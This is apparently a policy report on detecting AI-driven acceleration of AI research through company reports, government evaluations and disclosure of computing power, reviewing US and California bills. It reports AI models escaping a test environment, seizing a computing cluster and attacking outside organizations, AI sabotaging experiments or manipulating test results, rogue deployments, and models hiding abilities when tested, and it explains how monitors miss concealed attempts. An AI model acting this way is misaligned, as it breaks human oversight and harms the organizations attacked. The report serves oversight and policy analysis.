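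METR gets a lower figure, 1.4, when it includes other companies' models, and offers two explanations. The scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, which would make the doubling partly an illusion, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* suggested that the jump at Mythos might reflect an unusually large and unsustainable increase in training compute rather than self-acceleration. METR's finding that compute growth doesn't explain the overall acceleration counts against this, although METR thinks factors other than AI probably contributed in late 2025.

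A real speed-up now looks much more likely than not, and that could be enough to change a decision. If the government in the example raised its probability of faster progress from 70% to 95%, its probability of danger would rise from 10% to about 13.5%, and restriction would become the better choice. After that, only reassuring answers could change the decision. Learning whether bottlenecks will stop the speed-up would be worth 40 units, and learning whether oversight will keep pace would be worth 50. A government with a prior of 1% would still be far below the threshold.

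### Will bottlenecks stop it?

Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of the individual bottlenecks, and the finding covers only one year.

Cotra suggests watching whether the pace of AI progress keeps rising after it has about doubled. Each discovery is harder than the last, so AI has to speed researchers up more and more just to maintain the new pace. If the pace stays at about double while the models keep improving, the growing difficulty of discoveries is offsetting the gains, as in a fizzle. If the pace keeps rising, the gains are compounding, and Cotra calculates that a naive extrapolation would lead to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) within a year.

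The answer also affects how well a restriction would work. If a shortage of computing power is limiting experiments, a cap on computing power for research would slow progress directly. If AI can find improvements with very few experiments, the same cap would prevent less harm, which would raise the decision threshold.

### Will oversight keep pace?

The evidence here is thinner, and it isn't encouraging. METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026 and concluded in its *Progress Report* (2026) that AI agents inside those companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without people's knowledge. IFP recounts that in July, unreleased OpenAI models broke out of a restricted test environment, took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside organizations.

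These cases show that oversight already has gaps, but the government needs to know whether the gaps grow as research speeds up. Repeating the same tests of monitoring on each new generation of models could show this, while a single incident can't. A clear improvement in monitoring would be one of the few findings that could persuade a worried government to let the research continue.

### Will research ability carry over?

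Some of the workshop's participants found it self-evident that AI able to automate AI research would be good at most other things. Others expected companies to need costly new data for each field. Toner and colleagues trace much of the disagreement to two technical questions. The first is how many examples a model needs to learn a new task, known as sample efficiency. The second is how far a field depends on serial experimentation, where each trial has to finish before anyone can design the next. Even if AI research were fully automated, a model that needs many examples would take time to have much effect in a field that needs many slow trials, and governments could use that time to respond.

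The evidence is mixed. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) introduced a benchmark in July based on a complex board game and found that models struggle to learn from experience. The acceleration that began in 2024 was clearest in programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily check the answers, and Epoch AI warns that other abilities may not have sped up as much. However, IFP reports that current models can design working viral genomes and beat human virologists at troubleshooting laboratory protocols.

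Skill at AI research probably carries over to some fields more than others, so a government should ask about the harms it fears most. Cyberattacks consist largely of writing and analyzing code, and the skill carries over to them almost automatically. A government worried mainly about cyberattacks can treat the question as settled. One worried about AI that runs factories or develops new weapons still has a lot to learn, and could start by tracking how many examples each new model needs to master an unfamiliar task.

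## What can mandatory reports reveal?

Much of the evidence on these questions exists only inside a few companies. Outsiders can test a released model, but they can't see how carefully anyone checked the code that AI wrote for the next one. A government can require companies to report this. Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics of AI research automation, seven of which concern researchers and their control over the work. The rest are mostly experiments on AI models, along with breakdowns of computing power and spending.

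Most of the seven metrics are trailing indicators, which change only after what they track has changed. Chan and colleagues warn that by the time these metrics look worrying, there may be much less time to intervene.

| Metric | Leads or trails | Evidence for dangerous self-acceleration | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff surveys | Mostly trails | AI speeds up the teams building new models much more than the safety teams | Safety teams gain at least as much |
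| Researchers' time | Trails | People mainly direct AI and spend less time checking each output | People still design and analyze most experiments |
| Headcount | Trails | Fewer researchers, with no loss of output | Weak, because hiring can continue until AI can do every task |
| AI use in high-stakes decisions | Trails slightly | People adopt AI's plans for training runs unchanged | People keep overruling AI as models improve |
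| Oversight retrospectives | Trails | More serious defects get past reviewers | Reviewers catch defects sooner, even as output grows |
| Subversion incidents | Trails | More attempts, with equally good monitoring | Fewer attempts, with better monitoring |
| Permission lists | May lead | AI may start large training runs without approval | Approval rules stay strict as models improve |

These metrics show how much of the research AI does and how well people still control it, but not the overall pace of progress. For the government in the earlier example, learning whether oversight would fall behind was worth 40 units and learning whether AI would do most of the research was worth nothing, so it should care most about the last three rows.

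### How much of the research does AI do?

Staff surveys are easy to run. Researchers estimate how much faster AI makes each kind of task, how many hours it saves them and whether it could replace a newly hired junior colleague. They can also estimate how much AI will speed up progress over the next six months.

Survey answers are subjective. People may overrate AI while it is new to them and underrate it once they take its help for granted. If AI takes over a task completely, researchers may stop thinking of that task as part of their job, and the survey will miss the gain. Comparing teams avoids some of these problems. Suppose the people training new models report that AI makes them 3 times as fast, and the safety researchers report 1.5 times. The first figure is twice the second, and it still would be if everyone exaggerated by the same proportion. If that ratio grew from year to year,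 safety work would probably be falling behind.

Software could track researchers' time more objectively, using AI to sort their on-screen activity into categories. Chan and colleagues would count a shift from doing research to prompting AI and reviewing its output as strong evidence of automation. Review time also shows how much oversight people perform, but only when compared with the amount of output. If researchers double their review time while AI produces eight times as much code, each line gets a quarter of the review time it used to. The software would miss thinking done away from the screen, and employees may object to the surveillance.

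Headcount is less useful. A company that needed fewer researchers for the same work would probably have automated some of it. But human labor can become more valuable as AI takes over the surrounding tasks, so a company might keep hiring until AI could do everything. Outsiders can also estimate headcount from LinkedIn, so requiring companies to report it would add little.

Measures of how much work AI has automated may also fail to show large increases in the speed of research. By Amdahl's law, if AI does 95% of the work almost instantly, research can go at most 20 times as fast. If it does 98%, the limit is 50 times. A change of three percentage points, which a survey could easily miss, might therefore more than double the pace. Chan and colleagues give the example of research in which people only set the overall direction. Automating that step could speed up progress dramatically while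 barely changing the metrics.

The metric on high-stakes decisions comes closest to measuring that step. Whenever a company approved a training run, divided computing power between teams or released a model, the people responsible would fill in a short questionnaire. They would record whether AI had drafted the options, supplied the analysis or made a recommendation they adopted largely unchanged. They would also describe how they checked its work.

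This would be valuable because research judgment is where AI has lagged behind people. The official who gave each of the four trajectories a 25% chance might think there is an 80% chance that AI will come to make most of these decisions under an explosion, 40% under a fizzle or an expanding pie, and 10% under Amdahl's law. A report that this has happened would then raise her probability of an explosion to 47%.

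Answers to the questionnaires could still be misleading. Researchers may play down AI's role to protect their reputations. When they adopt its recommendations unchanged, either its judgment is excellent or they have stopped thinking hard about them. Telling which is true would require a record of how the decisions turned out.

### Can people still control the work?

An oversight retrospective examines how well people caught AI's mistakes. A company takes a random sample of AI's output, such as code changes and analyses of experiments. It records how people reviewed each item, which defects anyone found and when. If defects become more common while the level of review stays the same, AI's work needs more oversight.

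The latest figures will tend to look too good, because people have had less time to find defects in recent output. Suppose people eventually find defects in 10% of AI's output, but in only 4% during the first month. A company comparing last month's output with last year's would think that the defect rate had fallen by more than half, even if nothing had changed. It should compare batches at the same age, such as one month after production. Companies will also disagree about what counts as a defect, especially in scientific work, so a trend within one company is more informative than a comparison between two.

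In a subversion incident, an AI tries to undermine the research itself, for example by sabotaging an experiment or manipulating a test result. The company would record how it detected each attempt, how much damage the attempt could have done and whether the AI appeared to be pursuing a goal or had misunderstood its instructions. Because these incidents happen during real work, they are evidence of how a model behaves outside tests.

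The number of incidents means little without an estimate of how many the company missed:

| Attempts | Share that monitoring catches | Reported incidents |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20% | 20 |
| 100 | 40% | 40 |
| 200 | 10% | 20 |

In the second row, better monitoring doubles the reported number, although AI behaves as before. In the third row, AI makes twice as many attempts but hides them better, so the reported number doesn't change. A company can estimate the share of attempts it catches by telling an AI model to attempt sabotage in a controlled experiment. Chan and colleagues propose this share as another metric. Dividing the number of reported incidents by it gives a rough total, which may be too low if AI hides its actions better when it misbehaves on its own initiative than when it is told to.

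Permission lists set out what AI may do and which actions need human approval. The actions might include changing the code a company relies on, starting training runs or accessing sensitive data. Companies already make these decisions, so reporting them should take little extra work. The lists may also give early warning, because a company would normally permit an action before AI starts taking it. A government could tie a response to a particular change, such as the first time a company lets AI start a large training run without approval.

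Official permissions can differ from practice, because managers may grant exceptions freely or approve requests without reading them. Looser rules are also less worrying if AI has become more reliable than people. Chan and colleagues therefore recommend interpreting the metrics together. They would be particularly concerned if AI took a larger part in high-stakes decisions while the defects in its work increased.

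### How accurate does a report have to be?

Suppose a report on oversight raises an alarm in 80% of cases where oversight is falling behind and 20% of cases where it isn't. In the earlier example, 100 out of 1,000 cases are dangerous, and oversight is falling behind in all of them. It is also falling behind in 400 of the 900 harmless cases, where something else prevents the danger.

The report raises an alarm in 80 of the dangerous cases and 420 of the harmless ones. An alarm therefore raises the probability of danger from 10% to 16%, which is enough to justify restriction. The report is worth 22 units, a little over half the value of knowing for certain whether oversight will fall behind.

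If the report is right only three times out of five, an alarm raises the probability to just 12% and the report's value falls to 4 units. In this example, most of the report's value could depend on seemingly administrative details, such as agreeing on what counts as a defect or checking a company's figures independently.

### Who should see the reports?

Chan and colleagues recommend that governments set up confidential reporting for the most sensitive metrics, which cover AI use in high-stakes decisions, subversion incidents, computing power and spending. A company's account of its decisions could reveal its strategy to rivals. Details of a subversion attempt could show attackers where a company's systems are weak, and publicity might damage confidence in its products. A company that expects bad publicity also has a reason not to look hard for incidents.

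Companies might object less to publishing totals for the whole industry, which Chan and colleagues suggest as one option. But a total can hide a severe problem at one company. If five companies each report 10 incidents a year and one of them then reports 50, the total rises from 50 to 90, which could look like a moderate problem across the industry. METR's estimate of the acceleration at Anthropic similarly shrank when it included other companies' models. Officials need each company's figures, even if the public sees only the totals.

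Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. Companies would collect most of these figures themselves and could understate automation for fear of government intervention. Chan and colleagues suggest that independent organizations check the results or run the surveys. These organizations could see the confidential figures without publishing them.

### What do existing laws obtain?

Toner and colleagues found in January 2026 that the early reporting mandates did not focus on AI research automation. One example is California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, the year after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill. An analysis for the California State Assembly described SB 53 as "very light-touch". The law's main duties apply to developers that build the most powerful models and have revenue above $500 million, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. These developers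 must publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, and must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they manage catastrophic risks from the internal use of their models, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. They must also send the state summaries of their assessments of these risks, by default every three months. Internal use includes using AI to do research, but a company can meet these requirements without estimating how much of its research AI does or how much faster the work has become.

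Several companies chose to include some information about automation in their published frameworks. Anthropic's threshold concerns the overall pace of progress. A model meets OpenAI's "High" threshold if it helps each researcher as much as a very capable mid-career engineer would. A government can learn from either framework, but it can't easily compare the two companies, and each company can change its own threshold.

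A more basic weakness of the incident reports is that SB 53 may not require them even for serious incidents. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's escaped models attacked organizations including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), it is unclear whether this or any other incident of the past year met SB 53's threshold for a report. Under SB 53, a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident if it causes death or bodily injury. A model's deception of its developer to get around monitoring counts only if it happens outside a test and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

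Much of what the public knows about these incidents therefore came from companies' voluntary disclosures. The state had to use other powers to learn more. It subpoenaed OpenAI in September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), and sued the company in November. OpenAI has since acknowledged 79 other incidents in which it lost control of models or models reached outside networks, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026). When SB 53 passed, one supporter predicted in a California State Senate press release that it would help reveal threats "in a timely manner", but the reporting duty did not do so reliably, at least in this case.

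New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, and New York's gives companies 72 hours to report a safety incident. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, describes all three state laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. These main elements don't include regular measurement of research automation, though a company's safety framework may discuss it.

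The European Union's AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents involving general-purpose models that it classes as posing systemic risk. These are incidents that lead to harm such as a death, serious damage to property or the environment, or a lasting disruption of critical infrastructure. This duty, too, does not require companies to say how much of their research is done by AI.

Incident reports are useful for finding failures of oversight, but they are a poor way to detect self-acceleration. The pace of research inside a company could double without harming anyone, so there may be no incident to report. A government that relied on these reports could receive few false alarms and still miss most of the danger.

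AEI considers mandatory transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. This is a reasonable argument against fixing a long list of metrics in law, since Chan and colleagues expect their own metrics to need updating. A law could instead require companies to report on research automation and let a public office choose and revise the metrics.

### What would California's new bills add?

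California lawmakers introduced more than a dozen AI bills on December 7, 2026, the first day of the new legislative session. Focal News' *California Lawmakers Open Session with Sweeping AI Safety Bills* (2026) reports that the governor and the governor-elect support new rules. Two of the bills would give the state much more information about AI research automation.

| | SB 53 (law) | AB 1 (proposed) | SB 27 (proposed) |
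|---|---|---|---|
| Companies with the strongest duties | Revenue above $500 million | More than $100 million a year spent on frontier AI research and development | The five fastest-moving AI companies, according to its author |
| Main information | Safety frameworks, risk summaries and incident reports | The same, with broader incident reports and risk assessments before internal use | Monthly reports on models and the use of computing power |
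| Research automation | Covered indirectly, through risks from internal use | Recursive self-improvement counts as a catastrophic risk | Limits on the computing power that companies use for it |
| What the state could do in response | Seek fines for violations | Also issue emergency orders | Tighten or loosen the limits |

AB 1, the ASSURE Act, would strengthen SB 53. *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes recursive self-improvement as one of the catastrophic risks the amended law would cover. Developers would have to assess their models for catastrophic risk before using them internally as well as before releasing them. Assessment before internal use matters because a new model can start speeding up research as soon as a company's own staff can use it, which may be months before the public hears of it.

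The bill would also require developers to report incidents like those of the summer within 24 hours, or within one hour if lives were at imminent risk. The Office of Emergency Services could order a company to contain an incident or disclose information about it. The state would assign independent evaluators to work inside the largest companies, so officials would no longer depend entirely on the companies' own accounts.

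The value of the new assessments will depend on how the law defines recursive self-improvement. If the term covers only research that AI does without people, companies could correctly report that it hasn't begun, even while their progress accelerates sharply. If it covers any help from AI, every leading company is already doing it. Under either definition, companies could give the same answer whether or not their progress was accelerating, so governments would learn little from the reports. Asking for measures of degree, such as the share of high-stakes decisions in which people adopt AI's recommendation, would avoid this problem.

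SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, would link reporting directly to decisions about limits on AI development. White writes in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* that leading developers would have to publish monthly reports on their models and on how they divide computing power between safety research and advancing AI. Independent evaluators would verify the reports. The bill would also cap the share of computing power a company could devote to recursive self-improvement, and make it wait before using a new model to train others. The Office of Emergency Services would review both limits every quarter, according to Focal News.

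In the earlier example, information was worthless to a government with no power to restrict research. SB 27 would create that power and a regular occasion to use it. Reassuring evidence would become useful too, because a cap would already be in place, and companies that could show their oversight was keeping pace would have a case for loosening it. Such evidence changes nothing under SB 53 because there is no restriction to lift.

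Reports would not automatically lead to limits. Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act* notes that the office would first have to make regulatory findings and consider less burdensome options. That should prevent some needless restrictions, but officials could still receive an alarming report and do nothing. They could reduce that risk by publishing in advance which findings would lead them to tighten or loosen the limits.

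The reports would show how much computing power goes to each purpose, but the decision also depends on how much of the research AI does and whether people can still check it. Adding oversight retrospectives and permission lists would give the office better reasons for moving a limit. Chan and colleagues advise keeping detailed figures on computing power confidential, so the bill might work better with a public summary and a fuller report for officials than with full publication.

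Mowshowitz supports both bills, though he expects good objections to some of SB 27's main provisions. A year earlier, he would not have endorsed a bill like SB 27, for fear that the state would apply it badly or too aggressively. He now thinks recursive self-improvement could be less than a year away. The commentator Roon supports parts of SB 27 but worries about limiting a share of computing power. Another bill introduced the same day, SB 11, would impose a moratorium. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) describes the moratorium on self-improving AI in the lawmakers' package as temporary. If it passed, reports would mainly help the state decide when to end it.

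Monthly reports would be a large improvement on quarterly summaries. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every four months, it grows by about two thirds in three months but only by about a fifth in one. Reviewing the limits only once a quarter would lose much of that advantage. A change at the start of a month would be reported at the end of that month, and if the report came just after a review, the office might not adjust the limits for another three months. By then, AI could complete tasks twice as long as when the change began.

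## What can government evaluations reveal?

Evaluations test the AI itself, so officials don't have to rely on a company's own figures, as they would with a report on how the company uses AI. Evaluations can also give an earlier warning than reports, because a model must be able to do a job before a company can hand it over. For this reason, Toner and colleagues class tests of research ability as leading indicators.

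### How an evaluation works

The evaluator gives a model a task from AI research, such as making a training program run faster or reproducing the results of a published paper. The model gets the code, data and computing power that a person would need, with a limit on time or cost. Skilled people attempt the same task under similar conditions, and their results form the human baseline.

The simplest score is the share of tasks the model completes. Evaluators can also ask how long those tasks take a skilled person, as METR does when it calculates time horizons. For open-ended tasks, such as Anthropic's test on training code, they measure how much the model achieves and compare it with what a skilled person can do in a given time.

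Human baselines get more expensive as tasks get longer. Toner and colleagues think AI would probably have to complete tasks that take people several months before it could automate most AI research. If a government tested ten three-month tasks and had three people attempt each one, the baseline would take 90 months of skilled work. Even if all 30 people worked at once, the evaluators would wait three months, and by then the company might have a new model. METR already had to estimate, rather than measure, most of the human times for its longest tasks, which are much shorter than three months.

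### Tests are strongest where they matter least

Toner and colleagues arrange the work of AI research in four levels, roughly from the easiest to automate to the hardest.

| Level | Typical work | Benchmarks they knew of in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering | Writing, debugging and speeding up code; managing computing clusters; designing chips | Several |
| Experiments | Setting up experiments, gathering data and analyzing it | A few |
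| Ideation | Proposing experiments and working out what to learn from them | None |
| Strategy and leadership | Setting directions, choosing priorities and coordinating whole research campaigns | None |

SWE-bench, RE-Bench and CORE-Bench all give models tasks that somebody has already decided are worth doing. In SWE-bench, an engineering benchmark, a model has to fix problems reported in public software projects. RE-Bench compares models with human experts on seven research engineering tasks. CORE-Bench, at the second level, contains 270 tasks based on reproducing the results of 90 papers in computer science, medicine and social science.

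Tests of the top two levels are much harder to build. A realistic test would need research code, datasets and records of past experiments, which companies keep secret. Public versions of these materials may already be in a model's training data, so the model might reproduce the answer instead of working it out. Grading is also difficult, because finding out whether a research idea was good can take months of experiments.

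Anthropic's private test of research judgment, in which its models suggest a researcher's next step, comes close to the third level. It shows that evaluators can test such judgment, at least over short stretches of work. But another copy of Claude graded the suggestions, and outsiders can't repeat the test without the company's records. Choosing a whole research program, the top level, is a much larger job than choosing the next step.

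AI could master the lower levels while people still control the pace. Full automation also requires the top levels, and Toner and colleagues warn that there may be little evidence of progress there until shortly before full automation happens. They suggest watching how quickly AI moves from one level to the next. If AI took three years to master engineering and one more to master experiments, an official might expect it to master ideation within months. But that forecast would rest on very few data points, and someone who expects a bottleneck could reasonably reply that ideation is a different kind of work from engineering and experiments.

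### Evaluations as signals

The government in the earlier example starts with a 10% probability of danger and should restrict research if that probability rises above 11.1%. Suppose it can choose between three tests, each of which raises an alarm when a model does well. The rates in the table are invented.

| Test | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Probability of danger after an alarm | Value |
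|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | 98% | 95% | 10.3% | 0 |
| Experiments | 90% | 50% | 16.7% | 27 |
| Ideation, roughly measured | 70% | 20% | 28% | 38 |

Nearly every leading model passes the engineering test, whether or not dangerous self-acceleration is under way, so even a perfect measure of engineering ability could be useless to this government. The ideation test misses three in ten dangerous cases, but a positive result from it is much stronger evidence of danger. A government may therefore gain more from a crude first test of research judgment than from another coding benchmark.

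Officials also have to choose a cut-off, the evaluation score above which they treat the result as an alarm. Lowering the cut-off on the ideation test might catch 85% of dangerous cases but raise the false alarm rate to 40%, and the value would fall from 38 to 32. Raising it might catch only 50% with a false alarm rate of 10%, and the value would fall to 31. Lowering the cut-off helps this government only if each extra percentage point of false alarms brings more than 1.125 extra points of detection.

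### What weakens the signal

A benchmark is saturated once the leading models complete nearly all its tasks, and evaluators can then no longer use it to tell those models apart. METR's time-horizon tasks were already close to saturation with Claude Mythos Preview. A model that could handle 200-hour tasks might have scored about the same as one that could handle 20-hour tasks, although it would be far more useful in research. Once a benchmark is saturated, officials can either keep treating a top score as an alarm, which every new model will set off, or ignore top scores and get no warning from the test.

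High scores can also overstate how much a model would speed up real research. Benchmarks consist mostly of tidy tasks, because those are easier to specify and grade. Real tasks are often what Toner and colleagues call "messy": the instructions are vague, the work depends on a lot of background knowledge or on other people, and success is hard to measure. OpenAI's GDPval benchmark, with tasks from 44 occupations, is meant to be more realistic, but a model gets one attempt at each task and can't revise its work. METR's trial, in which AI slowed experienced developers down, is a good reason for governments not to convert test scores directly into productivity gains. Doing so would produce too many false alarms.

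Evaluators can also underestimate what a model can do. A company's researchers know their models well, so they can choose tasks that suit the models and avoid their weaknesses. Outsiders with a few weeks of access may get less out of the same model and miss a danger.

The most serious problem for detecting self-acceleration is that evaluators may test a model late or never, because companies often use new models in their own research first. Toner and colleagues expect that a company might keep its best model to itself for longer if automated research became important to staying ahead of competitors. So the models that speed up research the most may be the last ones governments see. The European Union's AI Act might not cover a model while a company uses it only internally and outside the EU.

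If the ideation test reached a random half of all models in time, its value would fall from 38 to 19. If it instead reached 70% of the harmless cases but only 30% of the dangerous ones, its value would fall to about 4, even with no change in the test's accuracy. The overall detection rate would then be 21% and the false alarm rate 14%.

Models can also recognize tests and behave differently in them, for example by hiding an ability or avoiding misconduct. Closer monitoring may not make up for this. The AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, reported signs in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening.

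### What governments can see now

In the United States, the main testing body is the Commerce Department's CAISI. It signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, and had renegotiated older ones with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. CAISI can test these companies' models before and after public release. These tests can help it judge whether the public should have access to a model, but they may come too late to help it judge whether the company should use the model to build the next one.

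President Trump's executive order of June 2026 created a voluntary system for developers to submit their most advanced models for government testing before release. The order explicitly rules out mandatory approval, according to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*. It also sets up a classified process for assessing what models can do in cyberattacks, as the Federation of American Scientists explains in *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*. Cyber tests help show whether research ability carries over to dangerous uses, but they reveal much less about whether AI can choose good experiments or whether its progress is compounding.

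The proposed Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would address this gap. It would instruct CAISI to track how AI systems research and develop later models on their own, according to the office of Rep. Whitesides, who supports the bill. Someone in government would then have the job of following the trend, instead of testing one model at a time.

The White House also reached an accord in September with SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. The accord originally had no deadlines, as Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. The companies have now agreed to hire external auditors and form internal safety monitoring teams by December 31, 2026, and are due to have minimum internal standards for technical safety controls by January 31, 2027. The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. If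 an auditor started in January and reported in the summer, the findings might describe models that the company had already replaced.

The accord and the testing agreements cover different sets of companies. Meta and Nvidia are among the six companies that signed the accord, but not among the five whose testing agreements Axios describes. Microsoft has a testing agreement but did not sign the accord.

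Keeping access voluntary may have advantages. Some participants in the CSET workshop who had worked in government praised companies' willingness to share information informally. A legal duty might give company lawyers more control over what officials hear, and an outdated list of required information could be hard to change. But voluntary access is least reliable when officials need it most, because a company has the strongest reason to withhold a model if it expects the results to lead to a restriction.

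Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), a campaign group, and other groups asked Senate leaders in September for mandatory, independent audits and more examination of models before companies deploy them internally. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns of extinction from AI, had raised a similar objection to an earlier Senate bill. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* argues that without a duty to disclose, a government can't know what abilities companies are creating before the public gets access.

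### Three bills in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three federal bills that would connect evaluations to restrictions. Each would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place.

The table draws on their comparison and on the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of the FRONTIER Act. That summary describes the July version, which Trahan has since revised, so some details may have changed.

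| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Who tests | Independent verification organizations | Independent verification organizations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| When | Continuously, at the largest developers (July version) | Before release | Before internal use and before release |
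| Standard | No binding federal safety standards | Government approval | Government safety standards |
| What a bad result triggers | Referral within 72 hours if a catastrophe is imminent, then possibly an emergency order (July version) | No approval, so no release | The Commerce Secretary can block the release |
| Research automation | Not a listed catastrophic risk (July version) | No direct limits | Possible limits on growth in capabilities or on inputs |

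Under the July version of FRONTIER, a developer with revenue above $5 billion that had spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years would have to retain a licensed verifier. The verifier could see unredacted records at any time and would assess whether the company had reduced a model's catastrophic risk enough for the expected benefits to outweigh the remaining risk. If the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, the Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final order up to 90, and renewal would require a new finding.

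Those powers are broad, but an evaluation of research ability might not trigger them. The July version defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The harm must come from AI that helps with weapons, commits serious crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful oversight, or evades control. A verifier who found that AI could do nearly all of a company's research would still have to show how this would soon lead to one of those harms.

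Requiring danger to be imminent could also make good evidence useless. An alarm from the ideation test raises the probability of danger to 28%, and restricting the research then reduces the government's expected loss from 280 to 128. But if officials read "imminent" as requiring a probability above 50%, they would not restrict the research even after an alarm, so the test would have no value.

Schiff introduced MONITOR on December 3, 2026, according to Targeted News Service. The bill would bar companies from releasing an advanced model without approval, so a reassuring evaluation could allow a release that the law would otherwise prevent. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect formalize what the Trump administration already does, despite the voluntary wording of the June order. The weakness is that a company might not need approval for a model it kept for its own research, because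 the requirement applies to release.

SAFE fits the problem of self-acceleration best. Government evaluators would test models before companies used them internally, and CAISI could require companies to keep people meaningfully involved in overseeing the work. It could also make them "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to development. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research. The sponsors are still asking for comments on the bill. The Commerce Secretary could order emergency halts almost at once, but most of the bill's other measures would take 18 months to start.

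The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), describes the emergency power as targeted at models that pose a serious and immediate danger. A slow, steady loss of oversight might not qualify, so the power to set standards and limits matters more for self-acceleration than the power to halt a model in an emergency.

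### Who should do the testing?

FRONTIER and MONITOR rely on private verifiers, while SAFE would have the government do the testing. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner opinion article about an earlier draft of FRONTIER, gives a practical reason for licensing private verifiers: "the tests don't exist yet". Competing organizations might invent good tests faster than a single agency could.

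The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that, with only about five leading companies, government testing could be faster and more independent than building a new industry of private assessors. The institute was commenting on OpenAI's proposal for mandatory testing by CAISI before release, and it warned that this requirement would constrain companies only to the extent that CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up with new models.

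If a company chooses and pays its own verifier, the verifier has a reason to avoid alarming results, which lowers the detection rate. The July version of FRONTIER would require annual reports to Congress on whether verifiers remain independent of the AI industry. Government evaluators don't need the company's business, but they could still become too close to the company staff they work with, or face pressure from ministers who don't want to restrict a successful national industry.

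Evaluators are likely to learn more inside a company than outside it, whoever employs them. *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026) called independent monitors within AI companies one of the most promising suggestions, and California's AB 1 would also place evaluators inside companies. These evaluators could use the company's own tools to test a model when staff first get access to it. They could also build the missing tests of ideation from private research records, as Anthropic did, but choose the cases themselves and have independent researchers grade the answers. If the company kept those records out of its training data, its models couldn't simply recall what had happened.

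During 11 weeks at Anthropic, METR found an acceleration that was hard to see in public data, but some of the evidence was redacted, so outsiders had to take part of the conclusion on trust. Evaluators with a legal right to report confidentially to officials could give them the full evidence without publishing the company's secrets.

SAFE's limits on growth would not be easy to enforce even with good access. At its recent rate, the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rises by about 3.5 points in three months, barely more than the margin of error for a leading model. Scores from a single quarter therefore couldn't reliably show whether a company had kept to a limit, and waiting a year for a clearer answer could be far too slow. The bill would also allow limits on inputs such as computing power, which is much easier to measure than capability.

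## What can disclosure of computing power reveal?

Companies plan, rent and pay for their chips, so they can measure computing power far more easily than research ability. A company could disclose how much computing power it has in total, how much it used to train a particular model, or how it divides it among research, training and serving customers. How computing power is divided reveals the most about self-acceleration, but the total is easiest for outsiders to check.

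| Disclosure | What officials learn | Evidence about self-acceleration | How well outsiders can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total computing power | How much research the company could run | Weak, because every successful AI company is growing | Fairly well |
| One training run | How much computing power went into a model | Moderate, because it helps to separate better methods from bigger budgets | Roughly, if the company publishes details of the model |
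| Division among uses | What the chips are doing | Strongest | Hardly at all without the company's records |

A company with a million chips could use most of them to answer customers' questions or to run AI agents that do its research, and the total it disclosed would be the same either way. The total is still useful as an upper limit on how much research the company can do, since experiments need computing power however good the AI is.

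### How a company divides its computing power

Chan and colleagues propose that companies report how much computing power goes to each stage of training, to evaluations, to experiments, to serving customers and to "internal inference". Inference means running a trained model, so internal inference covers the company's own coding and research agents. If internal inference grows faster than inference for customers, the company is probably automating more of its research.

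Suppose a company uses 10 units of computing power on its own agents and 40 on customers. If the figures a year later are 20 and 80, the company has simply doubled in size. If they are 40 and 80, its staff are probably handing much more of their work to AI.

The ratio can also change for innocent reasons. Customers may leave for a rival, or investors may want the company to put research ahead of sales. The company may also reduce the computing power needed to run models for customers but not for its own staff, for example by serving customers a smaller model.

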